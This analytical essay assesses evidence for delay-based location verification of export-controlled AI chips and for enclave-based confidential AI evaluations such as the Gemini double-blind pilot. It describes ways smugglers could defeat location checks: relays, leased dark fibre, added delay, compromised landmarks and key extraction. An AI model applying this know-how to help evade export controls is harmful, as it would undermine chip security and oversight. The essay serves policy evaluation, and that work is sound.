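A reliability claim is a claim that the system will do X at least some fraction *p* of the time across the conditions of use, *U*. It is incomplete unless it specifies *p* and *U*. A successful trial supports it only to the extent that the trial's conditions resemble *U*. If an opponent can choose the conditions, a high average across *U* isn't enough, because the opponent will choose those where the mechanism does worst. Premise 1 of the readiness argument is an existence claim, and premises 3 and 4 are reliability claims.

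It is tempting to conclude that a single event proves little and that a long record proves a lot. That is often wrong.

The Boeing 720's last flight, which lasted nine minutes, was the first successful remote-control flight of a four-engine jet and the first flight of any aircraft entirely on the treated fuel. The fuel could clog filters, and each engine needed a special device to break the polymer down before burning it, so it had been reasonable to doubt that an airliner could fly on it. All four engines ran from start-up to impact, which showed that one could, even though the plane then burned. The fire also disproved the boldest reliability claim, that the additive would prevent a fire after any crash. A single event can prove that something is possible or refute a claim that it never happens, so one successful attack is enough to prove that a security mechanism can be broken.

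The space shuttle's long run of successes showed much less about its safety than it seemed to. The shuttle had flown 24 missions without losing a crew before Challenger broke apart in January 1986. According to The New Atlantis' *If the Reagan Airport crash was “waiting to happen,” why didn’t anyone stop it?*, engineers had routinely recorded burning gas leaking past the rubber seals in the boosters since the programme began. The day before the launch, a booster engineer urged NASA not to go ahead because the shuttle had been sitting in 20°F cold, far outside the boosters' design range.

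Twenty-four launches is a small number for estimating the rate of a rare failure, but more launches in mild weather would have revealed little about the effects of cold. The engineer's objection was useful because it identified how this launch differed from earlier ones and explained why the difference was dangerous. The earlier leaks were ambiguous evidence. They could suggest that the seals weren't doing their job, but the shuttle's safe return each time could suggest that it tolerated the leaks.

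Sometimes even the count of successes is unreliable. In the 1991 Gulf War the United States fired 159 Patriot missiles at 47 Iraqi Scuds, and officials first reported complete success. Collins and Pinch recount that by April 1992, after several more careful inquiries, the number of Scuds that investigators were confident a Patriot had destroyed was close to zero. The Patriots may have hit more than that, but nobody could establish how many.

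A record of successful location checks could mislead in a similar way. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence could confirm the location of every chip it monitors, every day for years, while having no smugglers among its customers. If the service did accept a smuggler's false reply, it would record another success.

### Questions to put to a demonstration

In the flask crash, the organisation that owned the flasks chose the angle, speed and train. Even honest builders can overlook a hard case, so it helps if outsiders choose some of the conditions, or if the builders publish everything they tried, including what didn't work.

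The bird test for aircraft engines has written criteria for failure, and an engine that fails isn't certified. A reader can ask what result a prototype's makers would have accepted as a failure, and whether they would have reported it.

**Which parts were substitutes?** The flask held steel bars instead of fuel, and chickens stand in for gulls. Graviton had to emulate the chip hardware. Substitution is often harmless, but somebody should be able to explain why in each case.

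**Who tried to defeat it?** Nobody did in either crash. An attacker would look for weak points, which a runaway train cannot do. For a governance mechanism, a good answer covers who the attackers were, how much time, money and access they had, and whether they stood to gain from succeeding. If nobody tried to defeat the mechanism, the demonstration provides almost no evidence for premise 4.

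## Locating a chip by signal delay

The H100 prototypes in the dispute over the Chip Security Act measure how long a chip takes to send a signed reply to a landmark server, then use that time to calculate the chip's maximum distance from the server.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to go out and come back, so after a round trip of *t* milliseconds the greatest possible distance *d* is

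*d* = (200 × *t*) / 2 = 100*t* km.

One landmark narrows the chip's location to a circle on the map. With several landmarks, the chip must be where all the circles overlap. The landmark's clock can do all the timing, so the verifier doesn't have to trust a clock inside the chip.

Signal delay locates a chip much less precisely than GPS, which can be accurate to about three metres. But GPS signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre, and they are easy to fake. IAPS's 2024 report on the subject cites researchers who built a GPS spoofer for about $200.

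### Tokyo and Shanghai

IAPS works through the example of a Japanese company that buys a controlled chip when the nearest landmark is in Osaka. If the company installs the chip in Tokyo, a signal's round trip between the landmark and the chip takes 9.33 ms, based on measurements between real data centres. The chip must therefore be within 933 km of Osaka, so it can't be in Shanghai, which is about 1,360 km away.

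Now suppose the company resells the chip to a Chinese buyer, who installs it in Shanghai. The one-way time rises to 24.24 ms and the radius to 4,848 km, so the circle includes Shanghai, Tokyo and most of East Asia. The verifier can no longer rule out China, which IAPS treats as grounds for an investigation, but it can't tell where in the circle the chip is.

Both circles are wider than the geography requires. Tokyo is about 400 km from Osaka, so a straight fibre would return a signal in 4 ms, less than half the measured time. Real cables bend, routers add delay, and the route depends on commercial arrangements between networks. IAPS gives the example of a packet that covered about 11,050 km between Moscow and New York, which are 7,500 km apart. It also reports an average round trip of roughly 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, even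 though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

Signing widens the circle further. The IAPS times don't include it, because they come from ordinary pings. If the chip in Tokyo took 1 ms to sign, the round trip would be 10.33 ms and the radius 1,033 km. The circle would still exclude Shanghai, but it would include China's north-eastern corner, on the border with Russia and North Korea, which is about 960 km from Osaka. The measurement could then no longer show that the chip is outside China. A landmark in Tokyo would fix this, because the circle would be much smaller.

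The LessWrong forum post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* proposes measuring the network delay separately and treating the signing time as a constant. Its guess that signing takes less than a millisecond may be right, but someone would have to measure the time on each model of chip. Subtracting a fixed allowance for signing also gives the owner a reason to sign faster, because each millisecond saved hides 100 km of distance from the verifier.

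### Slow replies and fast ones

A chip's owner can delay its reply by any amount, making the chip look as if it could be further away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near, while a slow one provides almost no evidence of its location.

This suits export control quite well, because the verifier only needs to know that a chip isn't in a restricted country, not where it is. IAPS suggests a hard limit on reply times. A signal from Shanghai to Osaka and back over straight fibre would take at least 13.6 ms. A verifier that accepted only replies under 13 ms would pass a chip that really is in Tokyo, at 9.33 ms, and fail one in Shanghai, whatever cable the smuggler used. In general, the radius has to be smaller than the distance from the landmark to the nearest restricted territory.

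The 13.6 ms figure assumes that the signal travels through fibre. Radio and laser links through air or space run at close to 300 km per millisecond, so a chip in Shanghai could in principle reply to Osaka in about 9.1 ms, sooner than the honest chip in Tokyo. IAPS thinks this would take a great deal of effort and might not be feasible, because converting the signal between fibre and radio also takes time. To be safe, a verifier could assume the vacuum speed for every chip, but then the radius of each circle would grow by half. Based on some experiments with real landmark times, IAPS expects that honest chips would often fail such a check, perhaps more than half the time.

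A cheaper option for a smuggler is to lease dark fibre, which is spare cable that carries no public traffic. Signals on a private line still can't travel faster than 200 km per millisecond, but they avoid the detours and queues of the ordinary internet. This helps the smuggler only if the verifier converts delay into distance by assuming a speed below that limit, which a verifier would be strongly tempted to do.

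An unsigned note on how to implement the IAPS scheme recommends such a rule. The landmarks would ping one another, plot distance against delay, and use as their limit a curve above about 95% of the points. This makes the circles smaller and more useful, but the curve describes normal internet traffic, not a smuggler's private line. IAPS found that research on delay-based location usually assumes, often without saying so, that nobody will lease such a line, so no one had calculated how much nearer a chip could be made to look.

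The implementation note describes attacks with dark fibre as theoretically possible but demanding, and suggests that other checks, such as tracing the traffic's route, might expose them. IAPS estimates that a single strand between the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad and Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km away, would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month, a modest expense for anyone running a large cluster of smuggled chips. Even the physical limit on signal speed is of little use at such a short distance. A signal could travel from Gdansk to Kaliningrad and back in about a millisecond, so a landmark in Gdansk could rule out Kaliningrad only by requiring the chip to sign and return a reply in less time than that.

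### The H100 demonstration and NVIDIA's software

Supporters of the Chip Security Act often cite the H100 demonstration but give few details about it. According to Transformer, its landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs in Google's data centres. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, say that the prototype worked and call it "rudimentary". These two accounts and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's all omit the number of chips and the error in distance, and none mentions any attempt to fool the system.

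The Fund says that the method in general can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). That corresponds to a round trip of 0.8 ms, including the time the chip takes to sign. This is achievable when a landmark is very close and the chip signs very quickly, but it is optimistic as a general description of what pings can do.

Google's existing servers would be cheap landmarks, but the implementation note advises against landmarks in data centres that send traffic over a private backbone, as large cloud companies often do, because the backbone can add delay. Extra delay doesn't help a smuggled chip pass the check, but it causes more chips that are where their owners say they are to exceed the limit.

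NVIDIA's own version became public in December 2025. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025) described an optional software update that NVIDIA had shown privately but not released. The update would estimate a chip's location from its communication delay with NVIDIA-run servers. NVIDIA planned to offer it first for Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation features than earlier generations. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* reported an official as saying that the company was also looking at options for older chips.

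PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reported that the stated accuracy of NVIDIA's method was similar to that of IP geolocation, which estimates a location by looking up an internet address. This comparison covers only accuracy when nobody is cheating. An owner can defeat an address lookup by sending traffic through a server in another country, but a detour makes a timed reply slower. NVIDIA's method could therefore be much harder to fool, though the customer still controls the machine that the software runs on.

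Fleet Intelligence seems to be the finished version of this software. To learn how well it finds chips, someone would have to move one and try to hide the move.

### A rented server in range of 169 probes

The best-documented measurement used no device key. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, two researchers in Turkey acted as a customer who has rented a GPU and wants to check that the provider supplied the right machine in the right place. They timed connections from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices with published coordinates, to a server with a Blackwell B200 chip.

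They received replies at 169 of these probes. One reported a time that was physically impossible for its registered position, probably because its operator had entered the wrong location, and their method discarded it. The nearest of the other probes measured a round trip of 0.79 ms, which gives a radius of 79 km. Together the 168 circles placed the server within 44 km of the data centre that the provider had named. The researchers then tested the times against 11 decoy sites elsewhere and found them inconsistent with all 11.

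The result depends heavily on having a probe nearby. For another rented server, with an older V100 chip, 167 probes produced an uncertainty of 270 km, and the nearest useful one gave a radius of 298 km. In an earlier run, the researchers measured delays from a machine in Sofia to 30 distant points, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. That excluded nine decoy cities, including New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik. The paper reports nine out of eleven decoys excluded, although its list seems to contain ten decoys plus Sofia.

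A decoy in these tests is a point on a map that the researchers compared with honest measurements. Nobody moved a chip to Singapore and tried to make it appear to be in Sofia. The paper says that a host can delay its replies, refuse to run the test or cut the power, and that the guarantee suits "cooperative hosts". That may be enough for a customer whose provider is honest but has careless sales staff.

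### Research on deceiving location checks

Delay-based location predates concern about AI chips, and for most of its history its developers worried mainly about noise. They assumed that the operator of the computer being located had no reason to falsify the result. According to *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a design for proving where computers on a blockchain network are, the traditional methods are very vulnerable to participants who deliberately break the rules.

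IAPS cites a 2010 study by Gill and colleagues that dropped this assumption. They moved a computer's apparent location by up to 1,000 km by adding delay alone, and their attacks had a 74% chance of escaping detection. Shorter moves were harder to detect.

This result is consistent with the claim that added delay can only widen a circle, because the effect of the delay depends on how the verifier uses the circles. Many location methods estimate the most likely position, and someone can shift that estimate a long way by slowing the replies to some landmarks more than others. A method that checks only whether the whole region lies outside China is much less vulnerable, because the true position stays inside the region however much delay the owner adds. A dishonest owner can use delay to make this check inconclusive, but not to pass it.

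Ordinary pings don't protect the integrity of their timing, and other researchers found ways to make replies appear faster. By combining faster and slower replies, an adversary could make a computer appear to be within a few tens of kilometres of a false location the adversary chose. The chip proposals prevent much of this older kind of attack by having the chip sign an unpredictable number, so the owner can't prepare the right reply before the question arrives. This works only if the time the landmark measures includes the signing.

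### Relays and copied keys

A smuggler might move a GPU to China but leave a small computer in Malaysia to receive the landmark's messages. If the landmark times the GPU's signed reply, forwarding the message to China and back doesn't help the smuggler, because the trip adds to the measured delay. The scheme fails if the landmark instead times a reply that the computer in Malaysia can produce without the GPU.

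Some published designs don't rule this out. The LessWrong post suggests measuring the network delay with ordinary pings that don't verify the chip's identity. In the B200 measurements, the probes timed a connection to the host computer, while the identity check used tiny differences in memory speed that a program measured on the GPU. The researchers recognise the danger of relays and rely on the identity check to expose a different GPU answering in the enrolled one's place. They put both results into one certificate, but this doesn't seem to prove that the host and the GPU were in the same building.

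The problem affects any design that uses today's AI chips. The implementation note says that most of them can't run the location protocol themselves, so the server's main processor has to do it for them. It says that newer products that place both processors together have an advantage. The note would allow the main processor to pass on the GPU's signed messages but never to produce any. The published accounts of the H100 demonstration don't explain which message the landmark timed, so it is hard to know whether the demonstration met this condition.

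A copied key would defeat even a well-designed signature check, because the computer in Malaysia could then produce the signature itself. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, name two laboratory tools, the focused ion beam and the laser scanning microscope, that might extract a key from a chip in the attacker's hands. They don't report extracting one from an NVIDIA chip, and a smuggler would have to repeat the work for every chip, since each has its own key. That would seriously hinder a broker with a few hundred GPUs, but a state laboratory might find the work worthwhile, especially if it learned to do it quickly.

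Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its physical quirks instead. Their program makes the processing units of a GPU race repeatedly to increase a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter varies slightly from chip to chip because of manufacturing differences, so a record of that order serves as a fingerprint. The verifier sends a new starting number, or seed, each time, which changes the race so that the owner can't replay an old answer.

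They tested it on 24 rented H200s, NVIDIA's successor to the H100, with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each chip. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the registered record and tried to match the other two to it. Matching a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs identified every chip correctly, and the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval was 98.5%.

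These results are good, but they cover only 24 chips that stayed in one place. Tee and Happel list open questions, including whether fingerprints survive transport, a restart or a change in temperature. They also think it would take several rounds of red-teaming to show that nobody can compute a fingerprint faster than expected, or without the chip.

The hardest question seems to be whether an owner could make the chip finish sooner than expected. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the landmark subtracts before estimating the distance. An owner who finished 1% sooner would save 29 ms, enough to hide 2,900 km, more than twice the distance from Osaka to Shanghai. The paper mentions faster code and overclocking but doesn't estimate how much time either would save. Registering each chip before sale would also be slow. A daily check for five years would need about 1,800 seeds, and at eight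 runs per seed, as in the test, registration would take nearly 12 hours per chip.

### Landmarks and their cost

The landmarks are ordinary servers, so an attacker can try to take them over. IAPS cites a 2021 study by Jiang and colleagues in which attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km. Placing landmarks close to suspicious sites makes the circles smaller but also puts more landmarks within the suspects' reach. IAPS is particularly worried about landmarks inside China, where the military could get physical access to them.

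*BFT-PoLoc* and similar designs address this by assuming that some participants will lie and looking for a location that the rest support. The B200 measurement similarly discarded one impossible probe out of 169. That probe's error was presumably an honest mistake, though, and a single outlier is easier to spot than a group of landmarks that lie consistently.

Estimates of the cost of landmarks have grown. In 2024 IAPS thought that several dozen landmark servers would cover the world, with each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. It expected the whole scheme to cost under $1 million for several years. Fifty servers at the top of those ranges would cost $150,000 to set up and $325,000 a year to run. Avellar and Grunewald use a later IAPS estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, about 8 to 38 times the running cost of those fifty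 servers. The increase suggests that the early estimates were rough, and IAPS called its server prices "extremely tentative".

### Chips that don't answer

A chip can't reply to signals while it is in a crate. Avellar and Grunewald say that the method can't detect a diversion between export and installation, which is a serious gap because much of the smuggling happens then. Grunewald told Transformer that chips usually arrive legally in a country such as Malaysia, where a shell company relabels them, sends them on to China and then disappears.

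A missing first report could still be useful to the verifier if somebody had registered the chip at a particular site with a date by which it should be running. IAPS wants a central registry for this reason, and it treats chips that have never reported, or have stopped reporting, as suspicious. Without a registry, the verifier can't easily distinguish a smuggled chip from one sitting in a warehouse.

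Chips also go offline legitimately. The implementation note would have owners report resales and decommissioned chips, but a smuggler could falsely report that a chip had died. One check is to compare an owner's reported losses with a normal failure rate. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. Reported losses of 10% in a year would look suspicious, but a handful of diverted chips would pass as normal failures.

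### Careless resellers and determined states

The demonstrations support a limited form of premise 1 of the readiness argument. Timing from public probes can place a real data-centre server within tens of kilometres if a probe is close and the operator doesn't interfere. The support is thinner for signed replies from an H100, because advocates of this method haven't given a distance or a sample. Premise 2, that this is what the policy needs, holds for a chip that is running, connected and well away from a restricted border.

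Premise 3 extends the result to all the chips that the law would cover, and the evidence for it is patchy. The implementation note cites accuracy within about 100 km in Europe, using 80 landmarks, and similar accuracy in the United States, using 450. Smugglers don't concentrate on those places. Avellar and Grunewald name Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia as locations with a high risk of diversion. According to the note, providers may send domestic traffic abroad and back where networks are less developed, and accuracy in the permitted countries still needs to be tested.

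The cost estimates stay low even after the increase, which adds some support for premise 5, that the named bodies can run the mechanism in time.

Premise 4, that the check works when the owner wants it to fail, depends on the owner. IAPS distinguishes owners who fear discovery and spend little on cheating, owners who spend more but still want to avoid being caught, and owners who don't care who finds out. A company that sells surplus GPUs without asking where they are going belongs in the first group. It won't lease private fibre or cut open chips, so the system doesn't need strong defences to catch it. If the chips come online in Shenzhen, they respond too slowly or not at all. The existing evidence supports this use fairly well, even though nobody has attacked the prototypes.

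The middle group is harder to judge. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly used non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers to satisfy inspectors after the real servers had gone to China. A replica can't sign a challenge, so a ping would have exposed the scheme. But people willing to build dummy servers might also hire a network engineer, and they would have plenty of time to study the system.

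In an August 2026 IAPS report, Avellar and Grunewald nevertheless rate the effectiveness of delay-based location as "high", which they define as difficult to evade for all the adversaries they consider, including well-resourced groups linked to a state. They also explain that dark fibre and compromised landmarks can defeat the method, and state in an appendix that the ratings reflect their judgement rather than empirical testing. IAPS's more modest assessment from 2024 seems closer to what the evidence supports. In that report, IAPS expected motivated and sophisticated adversaries to get round the system, and compared it to an email spam filter, which is worth having although it misses the cleverest messages.

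A state that doesn't mind being caught has no need to fake a location, because it can keep its chips off the internet and they will still work. IAPS has suggested chips that slow down or stop working when they can't verify their location. This would make the check somewhat effective against such a state, but the Chip Security Act was drafted to avoid requiring this kind of feature.

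## Evaluating a model that the evaluator cannot see

A location check looks for one fact that a smuggler would want to hide. When outsiders test an AI model for dangerous abilities, both sides have secrets to protect, but both usually want the test to go ahead. Since 2024, several groups have built systems for such tests around enclaves, the shielded parts of processors. Separate organisations have trusted one of these systems with real secrets, which takes it further than the location prototypes.

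### What each side wants to hide

The developer wants to protect the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run the model and bypass its safeguards, so developers rarely let a copy leave their computers.

The evaluator wants to keep the test questions secret because a model that has trained on them, even by accident, tends to score better than it should. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites researchers who found strong evidence of this problem in about half of the 31 models they examined. Some questions are also sensitive. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) points out that a government may be unable to show a company its test set on a subject such as bioweapons.

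Evaluators can send their questions through the developer's customer interface, but the developer then receives them in plain text. Their confidentiality depends on contracts and promises not to keep logs. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, a Google DeepMind announcement, that such measures have long kept outside test prompts confidential. An enclave is meant to add a protection that the evaluator can check.

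### One evaluation, step by step

OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes open-source privacy software, has developed a procedure that goes roughly like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on what to run. One of them rents a machine with an enclave, which gives that party the power to switch it off but no other privilege.
2. Each side can supply a mock of its secret, such as invented questions in the right format, so that the other can write and try out code.
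3. The enclave attests to its software, and each side checks the signed statement. The statement also contains a fresh public key, and only that enclave can open what the parties encrypt with it.
4. Both sides review the program that will handle their secrets. It can't run until both have approved it.
5. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions. The enclave decrypts them in its protected memory.
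6. The program runs, and the enclave sends the result to whichever party the two sides chose. It then deletes everything else and shuts down.

The parties have to decide carefully what counts as the result. A developer could work out many of the questions from the model's full answers, but very little about them from a single score.

Step 4 is harder than it looks because the developer may want to keep its inference code secret too. This code runs the model and may reveal how the model is built. If the evaluator can't read the code, it can't be sure that the code doesn't copy the questions out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues propose letting the developer black out parts of the code while a tool checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. The list would contain operations such as adding two tables of numbers, and nothing that can send data over a network.

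### GPT-2 and five rows of biology

In 2024 OpenMined tried an early version of this procedure with staff from the AI developer Anthropic and the UK government's AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the partners used stand-ins for both secrets. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, replaced Anthropic's own models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public collection of biology questions and answers, replaced the institute's confidential data.

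The enclave ran on real hardware, an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's and NVIDIA's services checked signed measurements of each layer of software, from the start-up code to the evaluation program. The team didn't measure how much the enclave slowed the computation, but cited a figure of under 5%.

With everyone on the same call, proposing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which the machines needed only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The team considered this the main finding, because a faster chip would not shorten the other 27 minutes. Participants asked for a simpler indicator, like the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection.

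The outside researcher could see GPT-2's entire architecture, which a developer would not accept for a secret model. The team also warned that a large cluster might leak information through the timing of messages between its chips. The team described no attempt to break the system, which contained nothing secret.

Beers and Toner nevertheless used the trial to help argue that the technology was ready. They disclosed that the model and data were public and that the largest models would need significant engineering work. But they wrote that "the foundational research challenges have already been addressed", that companies could no longer treat privacy and security as conclusive excuses, and that interested policymakers could now focus on the law.

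OpenMined itself acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 trial didn't reach the central milestone, which was for two organisations to protect real secrets of their own. Government interest was also still at the research stage. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed) agreed in March 2026 to study the method with OpenMined, partly to inform voluntary standards. Beers and Toner were right that engineers could take the method further, but they wrote before anyone had used it to protect a real secret.

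### An audit on ordinary processors

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used a much newer model than earlier work, Llama-3.1-8B, and tested it on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and responses to toxic messages. But it ran everything on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which was a step back because at the time this meant using ordinary processors without an AI chip.

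Running the model in the enclave was slow and expensive. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, against 202 on an AI chip without an enclave. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without one, and $0.12 on the AI chip. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the AI chip. Most of that difference came from the lack of an AI chip, and the enclave itself accounted for a factor of only about 2.2. The paper reports a cost 21.7 times that of the AI chip, but that ratio is for the similar processor without an enclave. The researchers expect an enclave with an AI chip to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

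Fitting the model into memory also required compressing its weights. Inside the enclave, the compressed model answered 51.4% of the general knowledge questions correctly, while the less compressed version on the AI chip got 58.9%. The compressed model scored 52.6% and 48.6% in two runs outside the enclave, so compression is a likelier cause of the drop than the enclave.

The design's most original part begins after the audit. The enclave signs a statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the audit code and the questions, and posts it to a public log. When a member of the public later uses the model, a second enclave loads it only if its hash matches the audited model's. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score, so the user could check that the answer came from the audited model. Schnabl and colleagues give a protocol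 for this but report measurements only for the benchmarks.

They also let a developer audit the compressed model and serve the full one, as long as an enclave attests that it made the compressed model from the full one. This proves where the compressed model came from but not that the two behave alike, and the 7.5-point gap in their own results is a reason to doubt that they do.

Their ambitious adversary model includes people who can intercept messages, take snapshots of the machine's memory or observe the machine through side channels, indirect clues such as timing. They argue from the design that the system resists these attackers, but don't report trying any of the attacks. They acknowledge that someone might still extract a model through its answers, and that the published protocols leave out details a real system would need, such as protection against replayed messages. Everyone involved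 also has to trust Amazon, which supplies both the enclave technology and the cloud.

### Interpretability on 744 billion parameters

A score on a set of questions may miss problems that are visible only inside the model. Tlaie and Farrell argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) that outside evaluators therefore need to study a model's internals as well as its answers. In 2026 Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank where Tlaie has worked on the problem, tested whether evaluators could do this in an enclave. The account of the test, *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), was written for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform and so has an interest in the result.

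Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA H200 chips. It used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK institute, to copy out the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that confidential computing added 33–38% to the running time. Their breakdown gives 33.4% for GLM-5.1, so the 38% seems to be for another model they don't name.

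On ordinary use of GLM-5.1, the overhead was only 6.7%. A chip normally records the sequence of operations for producing one token, then replays it on a single instruction from the main processor. The interpretability tool can't copy anything out during a replay, so it turns the recording off, and the processor has to issue the instructions one at a time. The overhead is then greater because, in an enclave, each of those messages also has to be encrypted.

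The percentages understate the slowdown an evaluator would notice, because the interpretability mode is slow even without an enclave. The same work on the unnamed model took 0.445 seconds in normal use without an enclave and 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long, with both the enclave and the tool. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better design could keep the recording on for most of the model's layers, but nobody had built one.

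The trial used a model of realistic size instead of a toy model, but its weights were still public, since GLM models are open-weight and anyone can download them. CAISI also treats the next version, GLM-5.2, as open-weight in its own assessment. The H200 belongs to a generation of chips that doesn't encrypt direct traffic between them, so spreading a secret model over eight H200s would presumably expose some data to anyone who could tap the links.

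McCann-Sayles and Verma explain that attestation lets an auditor know it is testing the correct weights and lets the owner know that the weights are safe. They mention controls on which data may leave the enclave, but not any attempt to bypass them. These controls matter more here than in a test that returns a score, because activations are large and much closer to the model's workings. Each extra kind of access therefore gives a dishonest evaluator more material for reconstructing secret information.

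### Gemini and the questions no model had seen

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced an evaluation in which both sides had real secrets to protect. Its partners were OpenMined, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the benchmark consortium MLCommons, and AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent AI audits. They called the evaluation double-blind because the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the questions.

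The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI tested it on prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, an MLCommons safety benchmark. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. The technical report describes a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and a single H100.

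This was the first trial in the series in which someone would have lost something if the system had leaked, but Google wasn't risking its most valuable model. It had published the *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (Google, 2025) 13 months earlier and had already reported results for the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in March (Google, 2026). Trask and colleagues write that larger models will need clusters of many chips, which they list as future work.

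Their report gives an overhead of less than 5%, but cites a 2023 NVIDIA article for the figure and includes no timings or scores of their own. They say the main bottleneck has shifted from computing to the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, much as the 28-minute call in 2024 had suggested.

The enclave released the model's outputs, not just a score. AVERI decrypted them, and its staff judged them. Releasing the outputs was reasonable because AVERI learned about as much about the weights from them as any customer would.

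### Who ran the cloud

Trask and colleagues explain that cheating is still possible with an enclave, but would require the cloud provider and the chip maker to collude. This is reassuring when the cloud provider is a neutral third party, but in the Gemini pilot it was Google, the company the evaluators wanted to keep their questions secret from.

The pilot fell short of the report's design in three ways, all of which the report discloses. For example, the design has each party check the enclave's signed statement itself, without depending on any central service, but in the pilot Google's services signed and verified the statement.

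The design also calls for software that anyone can rebuild from public source code to get the same hash, which ties the hash to code people can read. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses Google's private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can reproduce the result.

The remaining shortfall is that the evaluators couldn't inspect all of Google's inference code or check it against the approved list. The code relied on proprietary functions, and replacing them all with open ones would have been too much work for the project. Code the evaluators couldn't read therefore handled their questions in unencrypted form. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.

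So the evaluators still had to trust Google's attestation service, operating system builds and inference code, as well as Intel and NVIDIA. The pilot probably protected the prompts well against accidents. An engineer looking through server logs would presumably not have found them, and they couldn't have ended up in a training set that way. The protection was much weaker against a deliberate effort by Google to obtain them, though nobody had accused Google of planning one.

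Some of this dependence comes from the products themselves and would exist in any company's cloud. In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*, the security firm CENSUS studied the same type of Google machine. CENSUS found that the basic attestation worked as expected, but that outsiders couldn't verify the firmware at its root and that the signing process concentrated trust in the vendors.

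Trask and colleagues don't describe anyone trying to break the Gemini setup. OpenMined says scrutiny from AVERI and Singapore's institute strengthened the system, which is useful but different from an attack. For comparison, NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days on an outside review of Private AI Compute, another Google enclave service. Even that review excluded the confidential computing platform the service runs on.

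### Three things that "it worked" can mean

The claim that an enclave evaluation worked may mean that the questions stayed secret, that the weights stayed secret, or that the evaluated model is the one the public uses. Anthropic's paper on confidential inference already treats the first two as separate problems, protecting users' data and protecting the model. The prototypes provide quite different evidence for each of the three properties.

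| Trial | Questions stayed secret | Weights stayed secret | Public uses the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2024 | Rehearsed with public data | Rehearsed with a public model | Not attempted |
| Attestable Audits, 2025 | Rehearsed with public data | Rehearsed with a public model | Protocol written, no measurements |
| Pour Demain, 2026 | No secret questions reported | Rehearsed with a public model | Not reported |
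| Gemini, 2026 | Real secrets, no attack reported | Real secrets, no attack reported | Not reported |

Confidentiality is difficult to demonstrate because a leak may have no visible effect. If the questions had leaked during the Gemini evaluation, the model would have given the same answers and AVERI would have computed the same score. A successful run therefore shows that the software can work with real assets, but it provides almost no evidence about leaks. Evidence of confidentiality comes from the design of the hardware, reviews of the code, and failed attacks. The Gemini pilot had evidence from the hardware design and a partial code review, but none from attacks.

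AVERI could look for signs that later Gemini models were trained on the prompts. Finding some would be strong evidence of a leak, but finding none would be weak evidence against one, since Google might have seen the prompts without training on them.

The pilot was a relatively easy test of protecting a model's weights. Google's model stayed in Google's own cloud, and the only outsiders it had to be protected from were evaluators connecting remotely. A developer would take a larger risk by sending its weights to a machine owned by the evaluator, a rival company or a foreign government.

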